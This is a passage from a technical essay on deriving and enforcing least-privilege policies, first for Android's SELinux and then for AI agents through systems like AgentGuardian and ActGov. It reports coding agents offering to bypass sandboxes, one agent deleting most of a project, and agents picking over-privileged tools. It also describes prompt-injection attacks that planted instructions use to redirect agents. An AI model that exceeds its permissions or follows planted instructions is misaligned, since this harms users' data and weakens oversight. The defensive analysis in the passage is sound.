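The owner can also deliberately trigger rare functions, for example by disconnecting the package registry or restoring a backup to a test machine. D'Antoni and colleagues give the example of an instructor who runs a mock class before the semester so that her teaching assistants use the permissions they will need. *Write SELinux policy* recommends that developers use the device themselves and test all its functions. However, such tests reveal only the needs someone thought to test, and their runs don't belong in the Good-Turing calculation because they aren't a sample of ordinary work.

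Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, can find requests that no test has triggered. If the code says to open `proxy.toml` after a connection failure, an analysis tool can list that file even if it has never been opened. The tool may also list files that the program never opens in practice, and it may miss file names that the program builds while running. For an AI agent, static analysis covers only the tools and scripts that the agent calls, not the order in which it will call them or what it will ask them to do.

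When many users do similar work, a program can predict what one of them will need from what the others do. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* gives the example of a university computer room. If most students have used it, a policy derived from the log should admit all students. Google Cloud uses machine learning to predict long-term needs because 90 days of usage may not include everything a person's work requires. Such predictions can also lead to permissions that nobody will need, and they help little when an agent is the only one of its kind.

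### Weighing the cost of a false denial

Since some rare needs will remain unknown, the owner has to decide which mistakes to risk. Let *a* be the expected number of times a year that the work needs a permission, and *A* the cost of denying it once. Let *b* be the chance that somebody misuses the permission within a year, and *B* the resulting damage. Keeping the permission is worthwhile if

*a* × *A* > *b* × *B*

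Suppose a recovery procedure needs to read a backup once every five years, and a failed recovery would cost €100,000. Removing the agent's permission to read the backup would then cost an expected €20,000 a year. If the chance of misuse is 0.1% a year and the damage would be €1 million, keeping the permission costs an expected €1,000 a year. These figures are guesses, but the ratio of the two costs would have to be wrong by a factor of 20 to change the decision. With the same risk of misuse, a permission that saves the agent only ten minutes a year should be removed.

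*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that putting the 95% upper limit into such a calculation can backfire, though it may seem cautious. After 300 clean runs, an owner who assumed a rate of 1% would expect false denials to disrupt 100 runs a day under enforcement. The owner might therefore keep a broad policy, which would leave the system more exposed to attack.

The paper recommends combining the data with what is already known, such as how often similar agents ran into trouble after earlier changes. Formulas that supposedly assume nothing in advance can't replace that knowledge, because they give different results. After 300 clean runs, two common formulas give average rates of 0.33% and 0.17%.

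Waiting also carries risk. Sanders and Yue point out that the risk from an excess permission grows the longer it exists, and log-only mode leaves all the old permissions in place. At 20 runs a day, an estimate of 0.06 means slightly more than one new permission a day, so another day of logging would still be useful. If the estimate fell to 0.005, the owner could expect about one every ten days. That may be few enough to handle after enforcement begins, if a false denial only delays a repair.

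Android's two-week limit makes sense for the same reason. On a device still in development, a false denial usually just leads to a bug report. Where a denial would break a function users rely on, the project's documentation recommends a policy that is too broad over one that is too strict.

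## Moving from logging to enforcement in stages

An owner who has finished observing can enforce the policy in stages. Android took more than a year to get from logging denials to enforcing rules for every process. Its developers documented the steps unusually well, both in Google's documents and in two 2014 talks by Stephen Smalley of the US National Security Agency, whose team adapted SELinux for Android.

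### Android's three releases

Each release could change whether SELinux enforced a domain's rules or only logged violations, and how much those rules allowed. Android's developers called a domain unconfined if its rules allowed almost everything.

| Release | Enforced with specific rules | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 (July 2013) | None | All log-only and unconfined |
| 4.4 (October 2013) | installd, netd, vold and zygote | Apps log-only; the rest log-only and unconfined |
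| 5.0 (2014) | Most domains | Enforced, but with loose rules |

#### Android 4.3

Android 4.3 did not enforce its rules, and those rules allowed almost everything. Two months before the release, *Make all domains unconfined* (gcondra, 2013) loosened the policy so that it wouldn't generate denials. Gcondra, a Google developer, planned to tighten it gradually.

An unconfined domain produces few would-be denials, so the logs from Android 4.3 probably contained little information about what each program needed. The release was probably useful mainly for testing whether phones still worked with SELinux running. The Android Open Source Project required device makers to support SELinux and its permissive mode, and to log violations without breaking apps.

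#### Android 4.4

Three months later, Android 4.4 enforced specific rules for four system programs. Installd sets up the folders for apps' data, netd manages network connections, vold manages storage, and zygote starts apps. *Protecting the Android TCB with SELinux* describes them as root daemons, background programs with extensive power over the phone. Although the new rules covered only 4 of 47 domains, they stopped attackers from exploiting a flaw in vold that had existed since 2010 and that Google didn't fix until version 4.4.3.

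Apps stayed in log-only mode but had specific rules, so their denials were more informative than those from Android 4.3. The Android Open Source Project's *Android 4.4 Compatibility Definition* required device makers to enforce every domain that standard Android enforced. It recommended leaving apps from other developers in log-only mode "to ensure continued compatibility". Device makers were also supposed to keep the standard policy until they had audited their own additions.

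#### Android 5.0

Android 5.0 left no domain in log-only mode. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Security-Enhanced Linux in Android* (2014), only the init process could run in init's domain. Device makers therefore had to write policies for the services they had added. *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild* (Reshetova, Bonazzi and colleagues, 2015) found recurring problems in the policies of several 5.0 devices on the market, so meeting the 5.0 requirements didn't guarantee a good policy.

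Enforcing a domain didn't always mean restricting it much. Smalley separately counted the domains that had specific rules on Google's Nexus 5 phone. He found 49 out of 61 in the preview of 5.0, and 62 out of 65 in the development version at the time of his talk. The three without specific rules in the development version were the kernel, init and a shell that init starts.

Samsung moved to enforcement faster than Google. According to Smalley's *Security Enhancements (SE) for Android*, the Galaxy S4 first shipped in April 2013 with SELinux in log-only mode. An update that October enforced the policy on every domain and left only the kernel and init unconfined. Google may have moved more slowly because its policy had to suit many manufacturers, while Samsung's had to work only on its own phones.

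### Loose rules before tight ones

After Android 4.4, Google's Nick Kralevich took the unconfined domains, except the kernel and init, out of log-only mode without tightening their rules. Those rules allowed nearly everything, so he expected the change to have no effect at first. He made it so that later restrictions would work, because removing an allow rule from a log-only domain blocks nothing.

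His note, in a copy hosted by Replicant, a free version of Android, also explains how to tighten a domain afterwards:

1. Remove the unconfined rules and put the domain back in log-only mode.
2. Submit this version to the shared code, so that the log shows what the specific rules would block.
3. Prepare a second change that ends log-only mode.
4. Wait a few days, then submit it.

During those few days, the domain loses even its loose restrictions. Android's developers solved this with a setting called `permissive_or_unconfined()`, which puts the domain in log-only mode on test versions of Android but has SELinux enforce the loose rules on the version for customers. Because the log comes only from test versions, it may miss rare needs that customers have.

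SELinux can also enforce rules that are specific but still allow too much. Installd was one of the first four programs under enforcement, but in Android 4.4 it could write to most files and folders under `/data`, where Android keeps app and system data. Developers later limited it to the types of file it needed and gave the files it created their own type.

The policy for system_server, which manages much of `/data` while the phone is running, was loosened and later tightened. Smalley's team first gave it specific rules that let it read and write everything there. Android 4.4 shipped with it unconfined, and later versions removed its access to data such as the store of encryption keys.

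### What the denials led developers to change

According to Smalley, wrong labels caused most denials, and correcting the labels usually resolved them. Other denials were harmless. On the Nexus 5, for example, a network program called netmgrd tried to load a driver, although the phone's kernel couldn't load drivers. The developers hid this denial with a `dontaudit` rule.

Sometimes a program did need access, but the obvious rule was too broad. rmt_storage, for example, had to read and write two storage partitions directly. An allow rule for their general type would have opened other partitions too, and a `neverallow` rule stopped the policy from compiling with that rule. The developers gave the two partitions their own type and allowed rmt_storage to access only that type.

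Changing the software can remove the need for a permission. Developers rewrote rmt_storage so that it no longer needed access to the kernel's memory, and stopped some programs from accidentally passing open connections to others. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Customize SELinux*, if a rule prevents a program from running because its code is outside the system partition, the best solution is often to move the code to that partition. A reviewer who looks only for missing allow rules would overlook these repairs.

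### Choosing the order

Android's developers divided the work by component, by rule and by strictness. The owner of the build-repair agent could do the same:

| What changes at each step | Android | The build-repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| The components under enforcement | vold in 4.4, apps in 5.0 | Restrict the test runner first, then the agent's other tools |
| The permissions that every component loses | Direct access to the kernel's memory | Block the access keys first, then the other repositories |
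| The strictness of a rule | Broad, then narrow write access for installd | Allow all of `.registry`, then only the three files it needs |

A team can restrict one permission at a time, even for components whose other needs nobody understands yet. Smalley (2014), in *Exclude audit-related capabilities from unconfined domains*, removed the unconfined domains' permissions to write audit messages and configure the audit system. A program that needed either permission would require its own allow rule. Few programs are likely to need such permissions, so restricting them should cause fewer false denials than enforcing a complete policy for every program.

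The best candidates for early enforcement are components that an attacker can do a lot of harm with and whose needs the owner understands well enough to make a false denial unlikely. This follows from the earlier comparison between *a* × *A* and *b* × *B*. Vold and the other three programs fit this description. Apps from outside developers were exposed to attack too, but Google couldn't know everything they did.

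A component's power alone isn't a good enough reason to enforce its restrictions first. The kernel and init were among the most powerful parts of the system, but their restrictions were enforced last. A change history hosted by Replicant shows that Smalley removed the kernel's exemption in February 2015. About two weeks later, Kralevich submitted a change called "fix MTP sync". The title suggests that restricting the kernel had broken MTP, which people used to copy files between a phone and a computer.

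The owner can also limit the number of machines at each step. The Android Open Source Project's *Validate SELinux* recommends trying a new policy on a pool of test devices first. An owner with many agents could begin with a few of them, or with a random share of their runs.

### Preparing for each step

#### A way back

Each step has to be quick to undo. Android 4.3 and 4.4, for example, required devices to accept separate policy updates, so makers could correct a rule without issuing a new system image.

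The safest way to roll back is usually to restore the previous enforced policy for the affected component. Returning that component to log-only mode also lets the work continue and reveals further denials, but it removes the old restrictions. Returning the whole machine to log-only mode because one program failed is worse. With a gateway like Amazon's AgentCore, the owner can return a single new rule to log-only mode and keep the others active.

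Once enforcement begins, the restricted software must not be able to undo it. In the Android version that Smalley described, only init could load a policy, and no process could switch SELinux to permissive mode. That would block the attacks in the Samsung logs that tried to make this switch. The build-repair agent likewise shouldn't be able to edit its own policy, even if it could correctly explain why a rule was causing a failure.

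#### An owner for each denial

Someone has to decide what to do about each denial. Android usually keeps the rules for each domain in a separate file, and its documentation tells device makers to address only their own additions. The domain in a log entry therefore indicates whether the device maker or the Android project should handle the denial.

For the build-repair agent, one person might handle denials from the tests and another might handle denials from the package registry. If nobody is responsible, the first person to deal with a denial may be a developer whose repair has just failed. That developer has good reason to allow the access and little reason to check whether the rule is too broad.

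#### An end date for log-only mode

Log-only mode can easily become permanent because it doesn't break anything. The system then appears to have a strict policy, but the policy protects nothing. The owner should set an end date at the start and require a stated reason for any extension.

Android built such a date into its releases. The Android Open Source Project's *Add neverallow checking to sepolicy-analyze* describes a switch that developers were supposed to flip shortly before a release, once they had stopped adding new policy. It turned every log-only domain into an enforced but unconfined one. The switch ended log-only mode on time but didn't add the specific rules that were still missing, so teams that set a deadline for enforcement also need one for tightening the rules.

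Device makers face a similar limit. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Implement SELinux*, they may start a new device in permissive mode only while they develop its first policy. A device left in that mode fails Android's compatibility tests. The later requirements in the project's *9.7. Security Features* prohibit all log-only domains, including those that makers add themselves.

### Enforcing too early

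If a policy blocks too much legitimate work, people may switch off the protection and end up less secure than with a looser policy. Restrictions on AI coding agents are a recent example. Many of these agents can run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files the commands can reach. The agent's maker sets the default limits without having observed the user's projects.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files. In 41 of them, a sandbox that didn't fit the work contributed to the problem. Sandboxes blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Some agents responded to a blocked command by offering to run it again without the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues write that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox completely.

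In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. This is one user's anecdote, but it shows how a user can turn off a restriction that blocks a small, legitimate task and leave it off for all later tasks.

The collection contains only misuse and security weaknesses that somebody reported, so the 41 reports, which make up 14% of it, don't show how often this happens. It leaves out people who disabled a sandbox without any harm and people whose sandbox prevented an accident. The same limitation applies to the 130 reports that Zhong and colleagues attribute to rigid policies, and to the 80 in which users had let the agent act without asking. The 41 also include sandboxes that allowed too much, so 41 is not the number of users who disabled one.

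To measure how much log-only testing helps, a study would have to compare the share of users who switch off a sandbox that was first tested on their work in log-only mode with the share who switch off an untested one. Zhong and colleagues didn't make this comparison. Their reports are good evidence that users disable restrictions that get in their way, but not of how many do.

Their own system, YoloFS, is designed to make a false denial less disruptive. When an agent requests access to a file that no rule covers, YoloFS can ask the user and add the answer to the policy, so the user doesn't have to remove the whole sandbox. It also holds back the agent's changes to files until the user reviews them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as with the usual restrictions, and needed fewer responses from users. But the protection for secrets still depends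 on users answering carefully, which was rare in Anthropic's experiment.

### Updates and the return of old permissions

A policy that fits today's software may not fit the next version. When Android 7.0 split its mediaserver program into smaller processes, each process could have fewer permissions than the original, but developers had to work out what each one needed. Since Android 8.0, device makers can update their part of the software separately from the rest of the system, so a new system policy may differ from the maker's older one. The Android Open Source Project's *Policy compatibility* addresses this problem.

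Old software can also prevent an owner from adopting stricter rules. *Working with SELinux on Android* (Gupta and Johnson, 2021) describes the policy for older devices with Qualcomm chips in LineageOS, a community version of Android. The policy ignores Android's neverallow rules because the devices' old programs can't comply with the stricter versions.

An update should therefore restart the cycle of logging and enforcement, but only for the parts it affects. A new component can start in log-only mode while the others stay under enforcement. If a new version of the package installer reads its settings from a different folder, the build-repair agent's owner needs to observe the installer again but can keep the ban on reading access keys.

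Permissions can also widen again without a major update. Each false denial gives somebody a reason to add an allow rule, but nobody has a similar reason to remove it later. Smalley warned that "what policy takes away, policy can give back again", especially when makers customise the policy.

Some changes to Android's policy, in a copy hosted by the software organisation Linaro, show how the choice of repair affects how narrow the permissions stay. A test of the random number generator needed a few system files that ordinary apps couldn't read, so developers gave those files their own label and allowed access only to them. In another case, a clean-up had removed many permissions from ordinary apps, and developers later restored part of the access. To fill a remaining gap, they let every domain read certain status information. This access is fairly harmless, but giving every domain a more sensitive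 permission could undo much of the narrowing.

Google maintains Android's rules and device makers extend them. According to *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (2018), the rules have grown so complex that they are hard to understand or configure properly. Copying drafts from audit2allow can add to the growth. The Android Open Source Project's *Validation & Debugging* warns that the tool suggests rules "to make the denial go away, not to make the system secure". Some growth is justified, because new features need new permissions and dividing one type into several can require more rules without allowing any more access.

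Neverallow rules limit how far permissions can grow back, if device makers can't remove them. Android's later requirements prohibit makers from changing the standard neverallow rules. Within that limit, the owner still needs a way to find allow rules that are no longer needed. It helps to record, with each new rule, the denial that led to it, the work that needed the access and the software version in use. When that version is replaced, the owner can leave the rule out of the next candidate policy and see whether the denial returns.

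## Policies learned from the recorded runs of AI agents

Android's developers worked out by hand which permissions each program needed. Several research groups have tried to automate this for AI agents by recording an agent's ordinary work, deriving a policy from the recordings and enforcing it on later tasks. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test of this method.

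### How AgentGuardian builds a policy

AgentGuardian starts from a record of what the agent did, as IAM Access Analyzer does, and not from denials. It works in five steps:

1. **Record the runs.** During a staging phase, users give the agent valid tasks, and a monitoring tool records its tool calls and the language model's reasoning. The method assumes that no attack happens during this phase.
2. **Map the sequences.** The system draws a graph of the order in which the agent used its tools. An arrow leads from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one run.
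3. **Group similar calls.** It turns each call into a list of 150 numbers. Most of them represent text, such as the tool's input and the agent's reasoning, and six are measurements, such as the time of day and the processing time. Calls with similar lists form a cluster.
4. **Generalise each cluster.** It looks for shared beginnings and endings in the inputs and drafts text patterns from them, which a language model then merges into a shorter set. For the measurements, it takes the range of values in the cluster.
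5. **Enforce the policy.** A later call must follow an allowed sequence and fit the pattern and ranges of at least one cluster. If it doesn't, the system raises an alert and tells the agent's model about the violation. It can also stop the agent.

The graph can be strict. The printed graph for one tested agent, which summarises research, allows a web search only after the agent has listed the files in a folder and read at least one. The folder is optional in the application, so an agent with no folder to read might start with the search, and the policy would stop it.

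A call has to fit the pattern of only one cluster, so a single pattern that accepts too much cancels the restrictions in all the others for the same tool.

### A small test

Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two multi-agent applications. Knowledge Assistant writes a summary on a topic and emails it to an address the user supplies. IT Support diagnoses computer problems from a user's complaint. For each application, they generated 100 benign inputs, using 60 for staging and 40 for testing, and added ten misleading inputs that the policy should reject.

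| | Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading cases accepted | 2 of 20 | 10% | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| Benign runs rejected | 8 of 80 | 10% | 4.4% to 18.8% |

The intervals, which are not in the paper, come from the standard exact method for proportions (Clopper-Pearson) and show which true rates are reasonably compatible with the counts. A policy that accepts one misleading case in fifty could have produced this result, and so could one that accepts three in ten. At 10,000 benign runs a day, the second interval means about 440 to 1,880 wrongly rejected runs.

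Even these wide intervals apply only to more cases of the same kind. The benign test inputs came from the same process as the staging inputs, so they probably resembled the staging inputs more than real users' tasks would. The misleading inputs were the researchers' own, and some look easy to catch. One printed example for Knowledge Assistant has the email address `gracewilson@@mail` and the folder `C:\Program Files`. AgentGuardian caught all ten misleading cases in that application, but an attacker would use a valid address. In all five printed examples, the problem is in the user's input, not in a file or web page that the agent reads later.

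Both accepted cases were in IT Support, where users describe their problem in free text. One example from the paper begins with a complaint about printing and then tells the agent to create a scheduled task. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that text patterns can't reliably separate benign from hostile instructions in free text.

Four of the eight false rejections involved unusually long inputs or processing times. The system already allowed most measurements to reach twice the learned limit, but some inputs were five times longer than expected and some runs took ten times as long. The other four involved a sequence of tools that hadn't appeared in staging, and none of the eight came from the text patterns.

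Another six benign runs failed because the agent's model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name, and AgentGuardian flagged the resulting call. The researchers counted these separately, which is reasonable because the calls were correctly flagged. Including them, 14 of the user's 80 legitimate tasks (17.5%) didn't go through. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4o mini, failures caused by model mistakes rose from 4 to 24 in Knowledge Assistant and from 2 to 13 in IT Support. An owner who changes the agent's model should therefore treat the change as a software update and observe the agent again.

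### A rule that is wider than its caption

Abaev and colleagues print one complete rule from the learned policy, which controls the files that the research agent may read. Its text pattern is

```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
```

A matching path starts with `./`, which means the agent's current folder, and ends in `.txt`. The part in between must match one of the three alternatives separated by vertical bars. The expression `[^\s]*` matches any characters except whitespace.

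According to the caption, the pattern limits the agent to text files in the `Cars` and `AI` folders, and within `AI` to files whose names start with `ai` and end with `-2025`. The first two alternatives do this, but the third is just `[^\s]*`, which accepts everything they accept and nearly everything else.

| Path | Allowed according to the caption | Allowed by the printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
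| `./Cars/prices.txt` | Yes | Yes |
| `./AI/ai-trends-2025.txt` | Yes | Yes |
| `./AI/draft.txt` | No | Yes |
| `./payroll/salaries.txt` | No | Yes |
| `./../private/passwords.txt` | No | Yes |
| `./AI/ai-trends-2025.pdf` | No | No |

The path with `..` leads out of the agent's folder, so unless another check catches such paths, the rule hardly restricts where the agent can read text files. The figure may contain a misprint. Alternatively, the agent may have read some text files directly in its current folder during staging, and the language model may have generalised from them too broadly. A pattern that excluded slashes, `[^\s/]*`, would have covered those files without allowing reads from other folders.

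The third alternative may be one reason why the text patterns caused no false rejections in the test. One of the benign sample tasks uses a folder called `./Cardiology`. The printed rule allows the text files there, but a rule as narrow as the caption describes would block them.

Twenty misleading cases were unlikely to expose the problem, because such a test reveals an excess permission only if one of the cases uses it. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that evaluations should also examine which unauthorised effects remain possible. For this rule, listing the existing files that match the pattern would have been enough to do that.

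The same rule allows file reading only between 07:33 and 20:25, apparently the earliest and latest times in the staging data. The caption describes these as normal working hours. The rule would deny a user's request for a summary at 21:00, perhaps only because nobody had run a staging task that late.

### Why fewer runs gave wider rules

If a policy lists exactly what an agent has used, further runs can only add permissions. In AgentGuardian, more samples instead made the patterns narrower. The patterns Abaev and colleagues derived from 10 samples accepted practically any input, while 60 samples gave a much narrower pattern for the tool that writes files.

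A likely explanation is that ten varied inputs have little in common, so the only short pattern that covers them all accepts everything. With more examples, the system can find groups that share a beginning or an ending.

Log-only mode wouldn't expose such a pattern, because a policy that would deny nothing produces an empty log, which an owner might take as a sign that the policy is ready.

The researchers considered using the remaining inputs to compare policies learned from different numbers of samples, but dropped this because the policies from ten samples accepted everything. Their results therefore don't show how error rates change with the amount of staging, or whether 60 runs are enough. The researchers also consider it impractical to cover all benign variation. Rare but valid inputs will fall outside the learned patterns, and generalising more aggressively to include them weakens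 the policy.

Recording more runs helps narrow a rule only if the new runs contain something that distinguishes the narrower rule from a wider one. In one test in *Generation, Not Selection* (2026), a study of policy mining with language models, the model recovered eight of nine rules exactly. It missed the ninth because a more general rule covered the same 54 permitted requests in the log. The general rule allowed a request that the true policy denied.

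### Learning from attacks and checking with a solver

AgentGuardian learns only from legitimate work, while *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also uses records of attacks. A language model drafts a policy from descriptions of the tools, recorded benign tasks and attacks that got through. The benign tasks show where a rule is too strict, and the attacks show where one is missing. The instructions let the model use evidence from an attack only to remove permissions. This should prevent an attack from becoming an allow rule, as long as somebody has labelled it as an attack.

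ActGov's rules refer to a fixed set of properties, called records, rather than to particular files or addresses. Examples include whether an action sends data out and whether a destination came from the user's request or from untrusted content. Each record has a limited number of possible values, so a program can check a policy against every combination of values.

#### What the solver proves

The program is Z3, a solver that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each security requirement, it looks for a combination of records *r* and a decision *v* such that

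*r* is a possible combination, and the policy gives *v* for *r*, and *v* violates the requirement.

If Z3 finds such a combination, the policy has a gap and the language model has to revise it. If Z3 proves that none exists, the policy meets the requirement for every combination of records.

Suppose a much simplified policy for the build-repair agent uses three records:

- whether the action uploads something (yes or no)
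- where the destination came from (the user, untrusted content or unknown)
- whether the agent has already visited the destination during the task (yes or no).

There are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. The agent must never upload anything to a destination that came from untrusted content. A draft rule allows an upload if the destination came from the user or if the agent has visited it before. Z3 would find the counterexample "upload, untrusted content, visited", which the draft allows. If the revised policy always denies uploads to destinations from untrusted content, no counterexample remains. A person could check twelve combinations by hand, but ActGov uses dozens of records.

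The check resembles the one that SELinux makes for `neverallow` rules, and it leaves three things unproved:

- **The records may be wrong.** A language model determines some of them, including where certain values came from. If it mistakes a planted address for one that the user supplied, the policy allows the upload and the proof is still valid.
- **The list of requirements may be incomplete.** Z3 checks only the requirements that somebody has written down.
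- **The policy may block too much.** A policy that denies every action would pass the example above.

#### Results

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer set of more open-ended tasks in which the agent often has to act on information from outside sources. AgentDyn combines 60 user tasks with 28 planted attacks to make 560 test cases. The researchers used half the cases to build the policy and the other half to test it. GPT-5.5 drafted the policy over ten rounds, and people reviewed the drafts.

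| Agent's model (AgentDyn) | Tasks completed without an attack: no defence | With ActGov | Successful attacks: no defence | With ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 60.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% |

For DeepSeek-v4-pro, these rates mean that successful attacks fell from 24 to 2 in 280 cases, and completed tasks fell from 46 to 36 out of 60. The fall in attacks is substantial, and this test is much larger than AgentGuardian's. But DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest of the four models, also lost over a fifth of the tasks it could otherwise complete. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded with ActGov, and the share of completed tasks fell by 4 to 14 percentage points.

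The test tasks were not entirely new. The researchers split the combinations of task and attack into halves, so the same user task could appear in both. All the completion rates for AgentDyn are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that this part of the test used all 60 tasks, including those that had helped to shape the policy.

Fully automatic drafting, tested over five rounds with half of the training data and no human review, gave worse policies. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as its model, the agent completed 53.3% of the tasks under a policy drafted by that same model, but only about 30% under policies drafted by Qwen3.6-flash or MiniMax-M2.5. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases under any of these policies, so the attack success rate hardly distinguishes a good policy from one that blocks most of the work.

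### Unfamiliar tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tested each policy on the other benchmark, where the tasks really were new. No attacks succeeded, but most of the legitimate tasks also failed. On AgentDyn, the share of completed tasks fell to 10%.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), which also learns from recorded runs, had a similar but smaller problem. The system records where each value in a tool call came from, because the value alone may not be enough to judge the call. In one test environment, some users want to email Lily White, while in other tasks a planted instruction tells the agent to write to the same address.

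Agent-Sentry learned from recorded runs of seven agents, including 3,299 benign runs and 2,081 successful attacks. A statistical classifier decides most calls from the order of the tools and the sources of the values. The system checks doubtful calls against a list of known values and, if they are still doubtful, sends them to a language model, which judged only 3.1% of the actions. The researchers tested the system on runs it hadn't learned from, first from the same collection and then from the original tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

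| System | Legitimate work on similar tasks | Legitimate work on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ActGov, tested on AgentDyn | 60.0% completed | 10.0% completed |
| ActGov, tested on AgentDojo | 75.5% completed | 22.4% completed |
| Agent-Sentry | 96.4% allowed | 64.4% allowed |

The rows for the two systems aren't directly comparable. ActGov enforced its policies while the agents worked, whereas Agent-Sentry judged recordings, in which an agent can't respond to a denial. Agent-Sentry's rate of blocking attacks also fell from 96.8% to 90.9% on the unfamiliar tasks.

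Sequeira and Iqbal give two reasons for the drop in legitimate work. The original tasks contain new sequences of tools, and their users often leave important details to a document. A user might ask the agent to pay a bill in a file without naming the recipient. The recipient's account number then comes from an untrusted source, as it would in an attack. The researchers expect that some legitimate runs will always be new to the system, and they propose updating it regularly.

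The abstract gives more favourable figures for the same benchmarks, with 95.1% of benign runs allowed and 94.3% of successful attacks blocked. The researchers got these figures by testing a version of Agent-Sentry on the same runs it had learned from. When they held back a fifth of the runs at a time for testing, that version allowed 87.1% of benign runs and blocked 93.2% of successful attacks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, repeats the higher figures as the system's result.

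### Activating learned rules one at a time

An owner could find many of these false denials by running a learned policy in log-only mode before enforcing it. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich et al., 2026) builds a similar trial period into the learning itself. A language model uses feedback on earlier decisions to propose rule changes, and a checking program rejects any policy in which two rules could give opposite answers for the same action. A rule that passes takes effect only once enough evidence supports it, and it stops applying if later feedback contradicts it. *VEPA* adds this stage because a rule can be valid and free of conflicts but still generalise badly.

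VEPA had the highest F1 score of the systems compared on three sets of safety and security tests. Both missed threats and false alarms lower this score. The result covers only actions to which one of VEPA's active rules applied, so it doesn't show how well the rules cover all of an agent's work.

The build-repair agent's owner would also have to provide feedback by judging whether each logged decision was right, much as in an ordinary review of would-be denials. Enough evidence would soon accumulate for a rule allowing the registry settings file, since the agent read that file in eight of fifty runs. There might still be too little evidence for a rule on `proxy.toml` when the main connection failed and the agent needed the file.

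## Why an agent's requests are not the same as its needs

AgentGuardian treats whatever an agent does during valid tasks as behaviour to allow. This is usually reasonable for a fixed program, because its code determines its requests. But an adaptive agent may have several ways to do the same job, and the one it chooses may use more access than the job requires.

### Several sufficient permission sets

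Call each way of completing a task a route, and let *U*(*r*) be the permissions that route *r* uses. A permission set *S* is sufficient if it contains all the permissions for at least one route:

*U*(*r*) ⊆ *S* for some route *r*.

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any permission from it would make it insufficient.

A fixed program usually has one way to do a given job, so it has one minimal set of permissions for that job. Once the program has done the job, the log contains that set, perhaps along with some harmless probing. Some fixed programs have a fallback, as when a package installer might try the cache if the registry fails, but a developer can find both branches in the code.

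After *n* runs of an adaptive agent, the log contains the union of the routes it took:

*L* = *U*(*r*₁) ∪ *U*(*r*₂) ∪ … ∪ *U*(*r*ₙ)

If every run completed the task, *L* is sufficient, but it may be larger than every minimal set. It may also leave out permissions needed for the narrowest route, if the agent never took that route.

Even a single route can have several minimal sets, because the permissions that platforms offer overlap. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* gives the example of reading a project's description in BigQuery, Google's database service. Either of two permissions is enough. One covers 286 operations in 10 services, including writing to BigQuery, while the other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. Neither contains the other, so which one counts as smaller depends on whether the owner worries more about changes or about leaks. Such ties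 affected 3.2% of the Google tasks in the study and roughly 30% of the Microsoft Graph tasks. The tasks came from the companies' published permission tables, so the figures don't measure how often working agents face this choice.

### The ten-run example

Suppose the build-repair agent makes ten successful repairs, each of which requires a missing library. It gets the library from the package registry seven times, from the local cache twice and from another repository once. A tool that drafts rules from this record would allow access to all three sources, though the cache alone might have been enough.

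| Rule for choosing permissions | What it grants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent used | Registry, cache and other repositories | Possibly two excess permissions |
| Everything it used in at least three runs | Registry | Access to an outside server, perhaps unnecessarily |
| Everything it used in all ten runs | None of the three | The repairs fail |
| The narrowest sufficient set | Cache, if it holds the libraries | The repairs can succeed without the other two |

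The seven fetches show that the agent tends to choose the registry, not that it needs to. It may do so because most instructions on the web use the registry, or because the registry tool has a clearer description. Unlike cache access, registry access lets the agent contact an outside server and download code published by strangers. The owner may therefore most want to refuse the request that the agent makes most often.

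The owner has to look in the cache to find out whether it would have been enough. If it held seven of the eight libraries that the agent got elsewhere, the owner could add the eighth and still not grant access to the registry.

Having several routes to the same result also complicates the Good-Turing estimate from the section on observation periods. A permission that appears for the first time may be another route to a result the policy already makes possible. Counting it as a new need makes the policy look less complete than it is.

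### Stronger tools than the task requires

Agents often choose powerful tools when weaker ones would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task, three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of these scenarios, in which the task is to change an employee's manager. The weaker tools use the ordinary personnel system, with its checks and notifications. One of the stronger tools writes directly to the employee database, and another can change every company directory at once.

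Any of the six tools could complete the task. Yang and colleagues had two language models check this, and people then reviewed the scenarios and discarded unclear ones. The agent had up to five turns, and its first call to each weaker tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before trying all three weaker ones.

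Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of the scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce the rate, which fell from 68.8% to 62.5% for one model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for another.

#### What such an agent would leave in a log

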